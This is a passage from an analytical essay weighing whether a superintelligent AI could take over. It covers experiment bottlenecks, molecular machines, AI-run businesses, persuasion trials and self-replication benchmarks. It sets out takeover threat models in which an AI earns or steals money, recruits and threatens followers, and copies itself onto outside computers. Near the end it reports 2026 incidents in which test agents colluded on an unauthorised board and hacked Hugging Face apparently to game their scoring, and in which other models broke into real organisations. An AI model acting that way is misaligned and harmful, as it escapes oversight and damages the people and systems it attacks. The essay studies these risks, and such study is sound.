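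These figures are also self-reported. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), reported that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude then investigated how staff carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the grades. Even if the grades are right, they show who does the work, not how much faster it gets done. If Claude leads a quarter of the tasks but staff must check everything, checking may limit how fast the work goes. The Decoder reported that human review of code had already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. By its own assessment, the company has also not seen a sustained doubling in its rate of AI progress.

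Outsiders have found that the hardest part of research to automate is deciding what to investigate and when to give up. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents, AI systems that work by themselves for long periods. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of AI use and extra computing power for experiments. The papers' original authors then graded the results as if reviewing for a leading conference.

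The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents proposed sensible ideas, much like those of the human researchers, but tested them on small or artificial datasets. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half their budget for AI use unspent. When automated reviewers criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats and carried on.

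Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders, who had spent months on their own answers, knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar failures when they repeated one test with a different company's model, and they planned further tests with newer models. They note that agents have beaten human experts at some narrower jobs, such as speeding up the training of small models. So AI may already be starting to improve itself through research that a computer can score, while people still judge what is worth doing.

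The most recent outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (5 November 2026). METR had unusually good access to the company and could publish its broadest conclusions about risk. But outside readers can't check most of the evidence METR found most informative about whether the loop has begun, because Anthropic redacted it, saying that it could help other AI developers move faster. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were still very uncertain about how to combine it.

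### Whether a takeover needs the loop

Clara Collier, who reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book for Asterisk, thinks their argument depends on a sudden leap in AI ability, although they give it only two sentences in the introduction and never defend it. They write that humanity gets only one try at controlling a superintelligence. Collier replies that this would be true only if today's systems were so different from a superintelligence that we could learn nothing from them. If AI improves steadily, researchers can learn from each generation before they build the next, and if several AIs are competing, people might have plenty of chances to catch one misbehaving. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but she wasn't persuaded.

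Mowshowitz and Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, agree with Yudkowsky on this. They argue that however gradually AI improves, there will be a first system that could take over if it tried. People can study the weaker systems that came before it, but those systems never had to choose between obeying and attempting a takeover with a good chance of success.

Collier's objection is stronger against the claim that disaster is nearly certain than against the claim that an AI could win. Mowshowitz's ten-step plan doesn't use the self-improvement loop, and the Sable story uses it only at the end, but both need an AI that ordinary research has already made very capable. Without a sudden leap, other companies would probably have AIs almost as good, which would make it harder for Mowshowitz's AI to stop all its rivals.

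## Whether thinking can replace experiments

An AI much smarter than people would still have to find out whether its inventions worked. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this would slow it down. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare the problem to a shopping trip. A shopper spends three hours getting groceries, two of them on horseback and one in the store. A car ten times as fast as the horse cuts the travel to twelve minutes, but the trip still takes an hour and twelve minutes, which is only 2.5 times as fast. No vehicle could make the trip more than three times as fast.

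Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. If you speed up a fraction *p* of a job by a factor *s*, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

In the shopping example, *p* is two thirds and *s* is 10, so the speed-up is 2.5. As *s* grows, the second term approaches zero and the speed-up approaches 1/(1 − *p*), which is 3.

Suppose a research project needs 40 weeks of thought and 30 two-week tests, each of which has to wait for the result of the one before. People would finish it in 100 weeks. An AI that thought 10,000 times faster would do the thinking in about 40 minutes but still need 60 weeks for the tests, so it would finish only 1.7 times as fast. If it could also learn what it needed from three rounds of tests instead of 30, it would finish in six weeks, or about 17 times as fast.

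| Two-week test rounds needed | Total time with thinking 10,000 times faster | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 60 weeks | 1.7 |
| 10 | 20 weeks | 5 |
| 3 | 6 weeks | 17 |
| 1 | 2 weeks | 50 |
| None | About 40 minutes | 25,000 |

Both sides can accept this arithmetic. They disagree about how many serial test rounds would remain, where each round must wait for the results of the one before. Extra thinking speed matters much less than the number of rounds. An AI that thought ten times faster than people and needed three rounds would finish in ten weeks, well ahead of one that thought 10,000 times faster than people but needed 30. Defenders would answer that faster thinking reduces the number of rounds, because the faster AI would have the equivalent of nearly 400 years to think during each two-week test and could use that time to plan a better next test.

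Yudkowsky's molecular scenario requires very few deliveries. At 72 hours each, only two would fit into the week he guesses. Thirty would take three months, even if every parcel arrived on time and mixing and measuring took no time. According to *Contra EY*, an essay on whether an AI could destroy us without trial and error, Yudkowsky's 2022 version also implies that people wouldn't have time to stop it.

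More rounds would also give people more chances to notice a secret project. If each round had a 5 percent chance of exposing it, the project would have an 86 percent chance of staying secret through three rounds and a 21 percent chance through 30.

### Ways of needing fewer tests

Yudkowsky and Soares give several reasons for expecting an AI to need few experiments. The simplest is that it might realise that somebody has already done the experiment, or that old measurements contain the answer if analysed properly. It might also run the experiment in a simulation, as engineers do when they train an AI to control a robot without using a real one. Simulation works well for robots because people already understand how metal limbs move, but the results of simulating a process nobody understands would only reflect the programmer's guesses.

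An AI could also run many tests at once. Suppose it has to find the right setting for a machine among a million possible ones, and each test shows only whether a setting is too high or too low. If it tests one setting at a time, it can halve the range with each test and needs 20 rounds. If it tests 100 settings at once, it needs only three rounds, though up to 300 tests in total. Yudkowsky and Soares add that a fast thinker could mix several experiments together and untangle the results afterwards, which human researchers avoid because the untangling takes them too long.

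Some work doesn't divide up like this. In the molecular scenario, each machine builds a better machine, so the AI can't test the third generation until the second exists.

Better instruments could shorten each round of experiments. *If Anyone Builds It* suggests that an AI might order one microorganism that makes many drugs instead of ordering each drug separately. The microorganism could save a lot of time once it worked, but it would be a new invention that needed its own tests.

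Finally, an AI could avoid a test by building something that works whichever theory is right. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of navigation satellites, which engineers equipped to keep time both with and without Einstein's corrections. This is easy with one doubt that has two possible answers. With 20 such independent doubts, a design would have to handle over a million combinations, unless its builder could cover each doubt separately.

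Their best practical evidence is the contrast between software and space probes. Programmers can test a change in seconds, so they try things and fix what breaks. Engineers can't do that with a probe on its way to Saturn, so they think much harder beforehand and give it general-purpose instruments that they can redirect later. This shows that people replace some tests with thought when testing is difficult. But the engineers have also tested most of the parts on Earth, and they still lose spacecraft to silly mistakes. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one team's software used imperial units and another's expected metric ones.

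The number of rounds a project needs also depends on how much each test reveals. Suppose a new machine has 100 parts, and its designer has an independent 95 percent chance of getting each part right at each attempt. The designer has only a 0.6 percent chance of getting the whole machine right the first time. If each test shows exactly which parts failed, and the designer redoes only those, the chance of a working machine is 78 percent by the second round and 99 percent by the third. If each fault hides the next, so that each test reveals only one, the designer needs about six rounds on average. If a test shows only that the machine doesn't work, and the designer has to redo all 100 parts, the designer needs about 170 rounds on average.

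The designer is equally able in all three cases. A cleverer one would get more parts right at first, and would probably also be better at working out why a test failed. Much of experimental science consists of working out why tests fail, and greater intelligence might save the most time there, but someone would still have to be able to look inside the machine.

### The genome and the eclipse

Yudkowsky and Soares offer two cases from history. The first is the Human Genome Project, which set out to read all of human DNA. By their account, its planners expected it to take fifteen years and cost $3 billion, but it finished two years early and $300 million under budget. The scientists mapped most of the genome in the last two years, using better methods and equipment.

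The project saved two years out of fifteen, or 13 percent, which doesn't suggest that clever people can make bottlenecks disappear. The final two years are more impressive. If "most" means at least half, the scientists were working more than five times as fast as their earlier average. But the project was unusually easy to speed up, because different machines could read different stretches of DNA at the same time. It also only required reading the DNA, not working out what it did. When the scientists finished, they had three billion letters and very little idea what most of them did, and biologists have spent the years since finding out, largely by experiment.

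The other case is general relativity. In 1919 Frank Dyson and Arthur Eddington used a total solar eclipse to check whether the sun bends starlight as much as Einstein predicted, and it did. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this test came eight years after the theory, but that careful thinkers didn't need to wait for it. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not. Scientists tend to discount a theory's success in explaining known data, because people are good at fitting theories to facts they already know. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a reasoner without that weakness could have given the evidence from Mercury its full weight.

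You get eight years only by counting from 1911, when Einstein's unfinished theory predicted half the true bending of starlight. Rain in 1912 and the outbreak of war in 1914 stopped astronomers from checking the prediction during eclipses. Einstein completed the theory in November 1915 and doubled his prediction without any new photographs. This is strong evidence that thought can correct a mistake before an experiment does. But one of the best physicists who ever lived still had the wrong number for four years, and anyone who had built something that depended on it would have been in trouble.

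In 1846 astronomers discovered Neptune close to where Urbain Le Verrier had calculated that an unseen planet must be pulling on Uranus. He later explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit in the same way, by predicting another planet near the sun. Astronomers looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. His reasoning was much the same both times, and only observation could show which prediction was right. A superintelligence might also have thought of Einstein's explanation for Mercury's orbit, but it would then have had two possible explanations and a good reason to test them by observation.

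*If Anyone Builds It* adds that a civilisation with spaceflight could have tested the theory more quickly, by comparing clocks on satellites in less than a day. That is true, and it shows how much the answer depends on what equipment exists. An AI that started with our laboratories could run any test they allow, but a test that needed a new instrument would have to wait until the instrument was built.

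### Systems too complex to predict

Lee doubts that any amount of thinking could replace experiments in biology. In his review for Understanding AI, he quotes the book's "best wild guess" that a superintelligence would need less than a week to "crack the secrets of DNA" and design living things to order. Yudkowsky and Soares describe trees as factories that copy themselves and turn air into wood, and infer that anyone who understood biochemistry deeply enough could build factories of their own.

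Lee thinks the first four chapters of the same book explain why it wouldn't be so easy. Yudkowsky and Soares argue there that engineers grow an AI instead of crafting it, and so can't foresee what it will want. They compare this to evolution, which gave peacocks enormous tails that make it harder to escape predators. If you run evolution again, they write, "you can't predict the specifics no matter how clever you are". Lee agrees, but thinks the same is true of living organisms in general, so an AI would have to experiment on them like everybody else.

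He has found a real tension, although the two cases aren't quite alike. To predict the peacock's tail, you would have to trace accidents over thousands of generations. Someone who changes one gene in a bacterium only has to predict what that bacterium will do over the next few hours. That is still hard, but the difficulty of predicting the tail doesn't show that it's hopeless.

One reader replied to Lee in the comments at Understanding AI that an AI wouldn't have to predict anything perfectly, only much better than we do. Another pointed out that in a chaotic system, where tiny differences grow quickly, nobody can ever measure the starting point well enough. Both are correct. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, measuring the atmosphere about a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by ten doublings, or 20 days. An AI could do a lot with 20 extra days,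 but it still couldn't predict whether it will rain on a given day next spring.

People manage in an unpredictable world by designing things that don't depend on the details and by correcting as they go. You can put a roof on a house without knowing when it will rain, and a pilot can fly through turbulence by correcting for each gust. An AI could do the same, and it could choose to build machines whose behaviour is easy to foresee. It has less choice about its opponents. If its plan depends on how eight billion human bodies respond to something, or on what a frightened government does next, it has to deal with them as they are. Correcting as it goes also requires feedback, so the AI would have to act, see what happened and act again, which takes much longer if each result takes a month to appear instead of a second.

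Some physicists make a more technical version of the argument, based on how much computation is needed. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2023), who simulates very small structures for a living, argues in *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* that better theory won't make experiments unnecessary. We already know the equation that governs how electrons behave in a material, but it's far too hard to solve exactly. If you divide space into ten points in each direction, an exact description of 28 electrons takes 10^84 numbers, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

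Physicists therefore use approximations, and must choose between speed and accuracy. With one popular method, a calculation for ten times as many electrons takes a thousand times as long, and with a more accurate method it takes ten thousand times as long. If the more accurate method needs 100 minutes for 100 electrons, it needs about two years for 1,000 and 19,000 years for 10,000. Even then, its result for a basic property can differ from the measured value by around 10 percent. In a plan with several steps of this kind, each calculation depends on earlier uncertain ones, so some critics are almost certain that at least one step in the molecular scenario would need trial and error.

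These numbers are less of an obstacle than they look. They measure the computation needed to solve the equation in full for any arrangement of atoms, but an engineer needs only approximate solutions for particular arrangements. The people who designed the first atomic bomb couldn't predict where each atom would end up, and didn't need to. Better approximations than today's may also be possible. Proteins pose the same sort of problem, yet a program learned to predict their shapes. But this doesn't show that every such problem has a shortcut. Defenders who are sure that a superintelligence would find one for molecular machines, and critics who are sure that it wouldn't, are both making unproven mathematical claims.

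Calculation also can't supply a fact that the AI has no evidence about. Suppose an AI has to guess an employee's password on the first attempt, using only a week of conversation with him. If the password is the name of his first cat, the conversation might contain nothing relevant to it. Defenders of the takeover scenarios usually reply that a clever AI would look for a flaw in the software instead. That would often work, and hackers do it all the time. It helps less when the missing fact is how a particular molecule behaves, because there is no software to exploit.

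### The time it takes to build things

Critics also point to how long it has taken to build other difficult machines. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from the first design to large-scale production, and the American aircraft carrier *Gerald R. Ford* took about ten years to build and fit out. Both required unusual materials, precise tools, and workers with skills mostly learned on the job. On this view, a clever AI that hired strangers over the internet couldn't build a molecular factory in a few months.

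The covid vaccine from the American company Moderna is a better guide to the minimum time needed to develop a technology than fighters or aircraft carriers. Their builders also spent years arguing about budgets and changing the requirements, and a hostile AI would not need political approval. In January 2020, Moderna's scientists settled the vaccine's design two days after Chinese researchers published the virus's genome. Regulators authorised the vaccine eleven months later, in December. If the scientists had finished the design instantly, the vaccine would have been available two days sooner.

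Most of those eleven months went to testing whether the vaccine was safe and effective. A hostile AI wouldn't care about safety, but it would need its own inventions to work. Still, Moderna's two-day design supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point about old data. Other scientists had spent years studying related viruses and already knew which part of this one to use. An AI that remembered every relevant paper might find many more problems that earlier research has nearly solved.

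One defender of the takeover argument compares a superintelligence to a speedrunner, someone who competes to finish a video game as fast as possible. Speedrunners finish far sooner than ordinary good players, even without exploiting bugs. But most of their speed comes from playing the same game thousands of times and failing at every part of it, which weakens the comparison. The same defender estimated that getting from a human-level AI to swarms of tiny machines would take between a day and five years. People would be helpless if it took a day, but might have time to organise a defence if it took five years.

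### Molecular machines as a test case

Diamondoid nanotechnology is a useful case because people tried to develop it and did most of the thinking first. In the 1980s and early 1990s, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed that tiny factories could one day assemble objects molecule by molecule and build copies of themselves. The favoured building material was diamondoid. Most chemists use that word for a family of small, cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, but supporters of molecular manufacturing use it for almost any very stiff material. The phrase "diamondoid bacteria" seems to be Yudkowsky's own.

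In the early 2000s, the researchers Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle started a project called the Nanofactory Collaboration. They hoped to assemble complex structures in large numbers by 2023 and have factories on the market by 2030. According to titotal, nearly everyone involved worked on theory, publishing calculations about whether a tiny tool could place two carbon atoms on a diamond surface and let go of them. In an early simulation, the better of two designs failed four times out of five. In a later simulation, it succeeded every time, which titotal finds hard to believe.

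Only one experimental team joined. Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham, had criticised the idea in detail in 2004 but thought it worth trying. His team began work on diamond in 2008 and stopped after ten months with a few blurred images of the surface, which were not clear enough to show whether an atom had been put in the right place. The team switched to silicon, which is much easier to work with, and flipped a switch made of a few atoms. The collaboration seems to have ended in the early 2010s without placing an atom on diamond.

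This looks like strong evidence for the critics, because years of careful calculation about tools proved useless for a reason unrelated to the tools. But the theorists could have learned about much of the trouble from Moriarty, without a new experiment. He had warned in 2004 that even the most basic step was nearly impossible in practice, having lost count of the experiments in which a molecule stuck to his instrument. An AI might learn such things faster than the theorists did, at least where experimenters had written them down.

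Scientists have made much more progress with other small machines. Around 1990, researchers at IBM spelled out the company's initials with single atoms. Chemists have since made molecular lifts and motors, and three of them won a Nobel Prize for this work in 2016. Others have folded DNA into tiny boxes, and one group used a DNA device against tumours in mice. None of these comes close to a factory that can copy itself. Moriarty told titotal in 2023 that nobody had yet used an atom-moving instrument to assemble even a simple three-dimensional structure, and that we were a very long way from Yudkowsky's scenario.

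titotal guesses that Drexler's factories are at least 60 years away at the present rate of research, if anyone can build them at all. Enthusiasts have a poor record here. In 1999 Yudkowsky guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

Defenders reply that the present rate is irrelevant because the scenario concerns what a superintelligence could do. One of them asked titotal to imagine a million superintelligences working for a few years. He put the chance that they would produce some kind of very powerful tiny factory at about 50 percent, but the chance of one made of diamondoid at only 5 percent. titotal put the diamondoid version at no more than 10 percent, but was over 95 percent sure that a self-replicator more impressive than a bacterium is possible in principle. The two agree more than you would expect about what is possible, but disagree about how long the experiments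 would take.

titotal sees a dilemma for the AI. If it relies on people in laboratories, it has to work at their speed. If it wants to do without them, it needs an automated laboratory, which people would have to build for it over several years. The defender thinks a year or two might be enough and that people could simply act as the AI's hands. However, he was imagining an AI with an obedient country at its disposal, which has already solved most of its problems.

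In the *LessWrong* discussion *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal says that the review examines one proposed method and doesn't claim to refute the danger from AI as a whole. Yudkowsky offered the molecular scenario only as an illustration, so he can replace it. The obvious replacement is biology, because living cells are already molecular machines that copy themselves, so nobody has to prove that such machines are possible.

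In the story, the molecular machines serve as both a weapon and an industry that lets the AI do without people. A disease might kill people, but it can't do industrial work such as repairing power stations. That is why Sable, which uses a virus, still needs years of human help and a great many robots before it can survive without people. If molecular factories turn out to be impossible or very slow to develop, an AI might still do terrible harm quickly, but it would struggle to take over quickly and survive.

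### What laboratories have found recently

AlphaFold 2 is the best example of a program that made many experiments unnecessary. Biologists often used to spend months or years working out the shape of a single protein. The program can predict many shapes in minutes, often accurately enough to use. But DeepMind trained it on about 170,000 shapes that laboratories had measured since the early 1970s and deposited in a public archive. It also draws on the results of evolution, because it compares each protein with related proteins in other species. It may therefore be less reliable for proteins that nobody has seen in nature.

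AlphaFold made some future experiments unnecessary by learning from about 170,000 protein structures that past experiments had determined. An AI could repeat that success wherever people have collected enough of the right measurements, but nobody has a comparable archive of working molecular factories.

Newer programs design proteins that don't exist in nature, which is closer to what the AI in Yudkowsky's scenario has to do. When researchers need a protein that attaches to a chosen target, they now often find one that works among dozens of candidates, where they used to screen thousands or more. Since they can test the candidates together, they may need only one or two rounds of testing. This is still far from designing several proteins that assemble themselves into a machine and getting the design right in the first parcel.

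AI systems have also begun to run laboratories. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported letting GPT-5 choose experiments for Ginkgo's robots, to find a way to make a protein more cheaply. The robots carried out about 36,000 reactions in six rounds of about 6,000 each, and the system cut the cost by 40 percent. This is the kind of parallel testing that Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, and few human teams would have kept track of so many results. The task suited this approach because the robots could repeat the same sort of reaction thousands of times and measure the outcome quickly. People still had to prepare the materials and load the machines.

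Claims about how quickly an AI made a discovery can leave out the human research behind it. Suppose a company announces that its AI discovered a new enzyme in a week, but biologists had already studied the enzyme for years and given the AI their findings. The AI may still have noticed something important in those findings, which would be an example of learning more from old data. But an estimate of how long the discovery took would have to include the biologists' years of work as well as the AI's week.

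For people with no training, good advice may not be enough. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) ran a randomised trial in which 153 beginners attempted a set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Some could use AI systems, and the others had only the internet. Of those with AI help, 5.2 percent completed the whole set, compared with 6.6 percent of the others. That is about four people against five, so the trial can't rule out that AI helped or hindered them by a fair amount. But the low completion rates suggest that the AI systems of mid-2025 couldn't turn most beginners into competent laboratory workers.

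The trial used models from mid-2025, and much more capable ones have appeared since. It also tested models helping beginners, which is the least promising arrangement for a takeover. An AI would have little reason to recruit beginners if it could pay an experienced laboratory to do its experiments, and the staff wouldn't have to know what the experiments were for.

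## Getting money, human help and computers

An AI that wanted an experienced laboratory to test its inventions would have to pay for the work. It would also need people to collect parcels and sign leases, and computers to run on. Mowshowitz rejects the idea that a program on the internet can't physically hurt anyone, because it could hire somebody who can. Another defender of the takeover argument expects a superintelligence to earn or steal a fortune within days or weeks and break into nearly every computer in the world. It could then get people everywhere to work for it by hiring, bribing, persuading, threatening or tricking them.

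Money, human help and computers each make the others easier to get. An AI can use money to rent computers and run more copies of itself, which can do more paid work. But it would start with other people's money and machines, which the owners could take back.

### Buying its way in

Mowshowitz doesn't think the AI would need elaborate schemes. It could look for people eager to sell what it needs, find natural allies and present itself as a benefactor. Each thing it gained control of would help it gain the next. He thinks that once it had employees who followed its instructions, it would have fewer disadvantages than any human plotter.

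How long this would take depends on how fast the money grows. An AI that started with $100,000 and doubled it every month would have $1 billion in a little over 13 months. Doubling it every six months would take more than six and a half years. A billion dollars would pay 10,000 people $100,000 each for one year, which would make the AI a large employer but still much less powerful than a government. Theft might be quicker, but banks and police search hard for stolen sums that large.

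Critics point out that governments can freeze accounts and block transfers. An AI with its own territory could avoid this, but other countries could then blockade it or impose sanctions. Vladimir Putin controls a large country and still struggles to impose his will on a neighbouring one. An AI would have to work hard to become as powerful as he is.

A program also can't sign a lease or own a company in its own name, so it needs a person or firm to do this for it. Critics think relying on a human front man would be dangerous for the AI, because it would depend on him to keep its followers loyal. He might demand more money, lose his nerve or go to the police. The AI could use several people who didn't know about one another, but each additional person might talk. If every helper who understood the plan had an independent 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that nobody reported it would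 be about 90 percent with ten helpers and 37 percent with 100.

Most helpers wouldn't need to know the purpose of their work. An electrician, for example, can wire a laboratory without knowing what it is for. Mowshowitz expects his AI to keep operating after the public finds out about it. The front man is a bigger problem for an AI like Sable, which needs secrecy for years.

### What AI-run businesses have earned

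Since 2025 several companies have let AI agents run real businesses, with poor early results. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that studies AI safety, found that its agents used tools well and handled small tasks, but planned badly and put pleasing customers ahead of making money. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none of the agents had made a meaningful profit, even though the company's staff regularly stepped in to help.

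An AI agent called Claudius ran a vending machine for Anthropic, and customers easily talked it into giving things away. Andon Labs then put it under an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set targets such as selling 100 items in a week. Claudius became less generous and eventually made a profit. According to Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies*, this may have happened only because customers grew tired of pressing it for deals. Reporters from the *Wall Street Journal* were more persistent with another AI-run machine and got its whole stock for free.

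Andon Labs tried something harder in April 2026, when it signed a three-year lease on a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a store and make a profit. Luna chose the stock and the prices, designed the brand, commissioned a mural and hired the staff. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, a mid-range Anthropic model.

etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that Luna had a little over $60,000 left after five months. The shop had taken in about $20,000, roughly what Andon Labs had paid for the AI alone. Luna was charging $48 for a book that normally costs $25. The remaining balance implies that Luna spent only about $60,000. But Good Morning America put the rent at around $7,500 a month and Luna's early spending on stock at around $15,000. With the cost of the AI, that comes to about $72,500 over five months,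 before wages. Andon Labs is presumably paying some of these bills separately, so the real loss is probably larger than the balance suggests.

Luna also struggled to manage people. One employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had forgotten it. Andon Labs told Luna to look up its own rules and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna then recommended dismissal, which people at the company reviewed and carried out. One of the founders said a human boss would probably have acted much sooner.

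Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes an interview in which a clerk said it was almost as though he ran the shop himself while an AI kept a checklist. He sometimes ignores requests from Luna, the AI, to check something in the back room, because that would leave nobody watching the shop. Luna has repeatedly mistaken an electrical cover in the floor for a loose coaster and asked him to pick it up. He still considers Luna a decent manager because it is flexible about time off.

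These mistakes are partly about the physical world, which Luna sees only through cameras and photographs. At a café Andon Labs opened in Stockholm, another agent ordered 120 eggs although there was no stove. When staff objected, it suggested using a high-speed oven, and they had to explain that the eggs would probably explode (Willison 2026). An AI directing a secret laboratory through hired strangers would have the same limited view and depend on them to correct its mistakes.

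Hiring went much better than selling. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, read the applications, interviewed people by phone and made offers, according to Fortune (2026). People are evidently willing to work for an AI, at least when a human company guarantees their pay. Andon Labs legally employs everyone at Luna's shop, so the experiment doesn't show how many would work for an AI without a company to employ them.

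Buying an established business may be easier than starting one. Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, bought three small online businesses and put a network of agents called Steve in charge. Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*, reports that one business increased its monthly revenue by 127.7 percent, while another's revenue was 3 percent below its level at purchase. Skyfall had owned the third too briefly to judge. These figures come from the company and measure revenue, not profit. A human owner still sets the direction and approves the most important decisions. Two agents once kept passing the same website update back and forth because neither would take responsibility for it. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a third agent settles such disputes.

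Two other founders, who had already built two automated biology laboratories, told an agent to manage building another, according to The Irish Times' *No employees and prototypes within days* (2026). The agent handles a budget of about $500,000, buys the instruments and instructs contractors. An investor told the newspaper about a start-up that had no employees but was already testing a drug on animals, with agents driving the choice of disease, the research and the trial's design.

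That is stronger evidence for the defenders than a failing gift shop, because an AI would need this kind of help to test its inventions. But the founders provided the money and the legal identity, and the agent could truthfully tell suppliers who it was working for. A hostile AI would have to get all of this by deception or find owners who didn't ask questions.

A clever program would also make more money selling work it is good at, such as writing software, than running a gift shop with a high rent. People already pay AI companies large sums for that work, and the companies keep the money. So the poll respondents who were confident that a superintelligence could earn a living were probably right. It would be harder for it to keep the earnings and spend them without its owner's permission, and none of these experiments tested that.

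### Persuasion and loyalty

Money can buy people's labour, but an AI that planned to take control might also need followers who stayed when the payments stopped or the danger grew. Napoleon, Genghis Khan and Hitler attracted huge followings through personal presence, oratory and a record of success, and critics doubt that an AI could do the same through text or video. They also ask where an AI would learn to handle people, since humans need years of practice and many very intelligent ones never become good at it.

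*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader in nearly 19,000 conversations. Participants in Britain rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had helped choose the topics and been paid to research them.

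The debaters moved people's ratings by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. When the researchers let the debaters practise against the AI and study what it would have said in their place, the debaters improved only slightly, and the AI was still more persuasive. None of the 318 estimates for individual human persuaders was higher than the AI's average.

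The AI won through the length and speed of its replies, not through charm. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. False claims seemed to persuade people about as well as true ones. An AI would keep this advantage in any text conversation, but it might lose much of it in a room where everyone has to speak at the same pace.

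In the last experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether AI could persuade people to give money. Participants talked to an AI or a professional fundraiser, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a neutral chat. The AI increased it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

Giving 21 pence to a respected charity is very different from obeying an AI. The participants had only just received the money, the cause was good, and nobody was urging them to refuse. A loyal follower would have to do costly or frightening things repeatedly, while family, police and perhaps other AIs argued against it.

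The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants again, typically ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. After about four and a half months, people who had talked to the AI were no more likely than others to make a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues add that an AI can persuade only the people it can reach, and that outside a paid study few people will sit through 14 minutes of political argument with a stranger.

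Defenders can reply that a single conversation is the wrong comparison, because an AI could talk to the same person every day for years. Hundreds of millions of people already use chatbots every week. Text can also create strong attachments, and some victims of romance scams send their savings to people they have never met. The AI wouldn't need to win over the average person. If one user in 10,000 would do almost anything for it, an AI with 100 million users would have 10,000 devoted followers. But they might not be the people it needs, because someone lonely enough to obey a chatbot is not especially likely to command an army or run a power station.

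An AI might do better to win over a few people who already have power. One defender cites Stalin, who gained control of a huge country through intrigue with merely human intelligence. A critic replied that Stalin already held a powerful office, General Secretary of the Communist Party, and was willing to wait. He took that office in 1922 and didn't defeat his main rivals until about 1929. An AI could probably plot faster than Stalin, but the people it plotted with would still take time to form and break alliances.

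In discussing a novel about a fairly simple computer program that recruits clever people, Mowshowitz considers how an AI might keep its followers. The program protects and rewards those who follow orders and threatens to kill those who disobey or talk. He thinks quite a lot of people would accept such a deal, and more would if the program seemed to support a cause they cared about. But the program can also tell when people are lying, which is the only speculative technology the story depends on. Without it, an AI would have much more trouble knowing which of its followers had gone to the police.

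### Computers to run on

Copies are useful to an AI only if it has somewhere to run them. Some critics think a superintelligence couldn't survive outside the AI companies at present, because the largest models need many chips joined by very fast connections. Thousands of hacked home computers wouldn't be a good substitute. Defenders expect future systems to need much less hardware. Both could be right, in which case the danger of escape would grow as software became more efficient.

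In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that test the skills an AI would need to copy itself without permission. The tasks fall into 20 groups and cover getting money and computers, obtaining a copy of the model, starting it elsewhere and keeping it running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models tested, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts for 15 of the 20 groups, and for nine groups on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models had trouble passing identity checks and setting up copies that would last. The Institute concluded that the models were not yet a credible threat but were improving quickly.

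Counting a task as solved if a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts makes the model look more reliable than it is. A model that succeeds only 7 percent of the time has about an even chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. Those odds may be good enough for an AI that can fail nine times without anybody noticing. If an early failure would alert the company that owns the computers, the 7 percent success rate matters more.

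By 2026 the Institute was testing much stronger systems. One of its tests simulates a company network that an attacker must take over in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts. However, nobody was defending the simulated network, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

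### The break-ins of 2026

AI agents broke into real companies the same year. The largest known case began on 11 July, when agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a shared board that nobody had authorised. About 700 of them joined the attack, which seemed to be aimed mainly at working out how the test would score them.

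The attack lasted until 13 July. Hugging Face announced it three days later, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and then moved to contain them. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests, some as early as April. Malware from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

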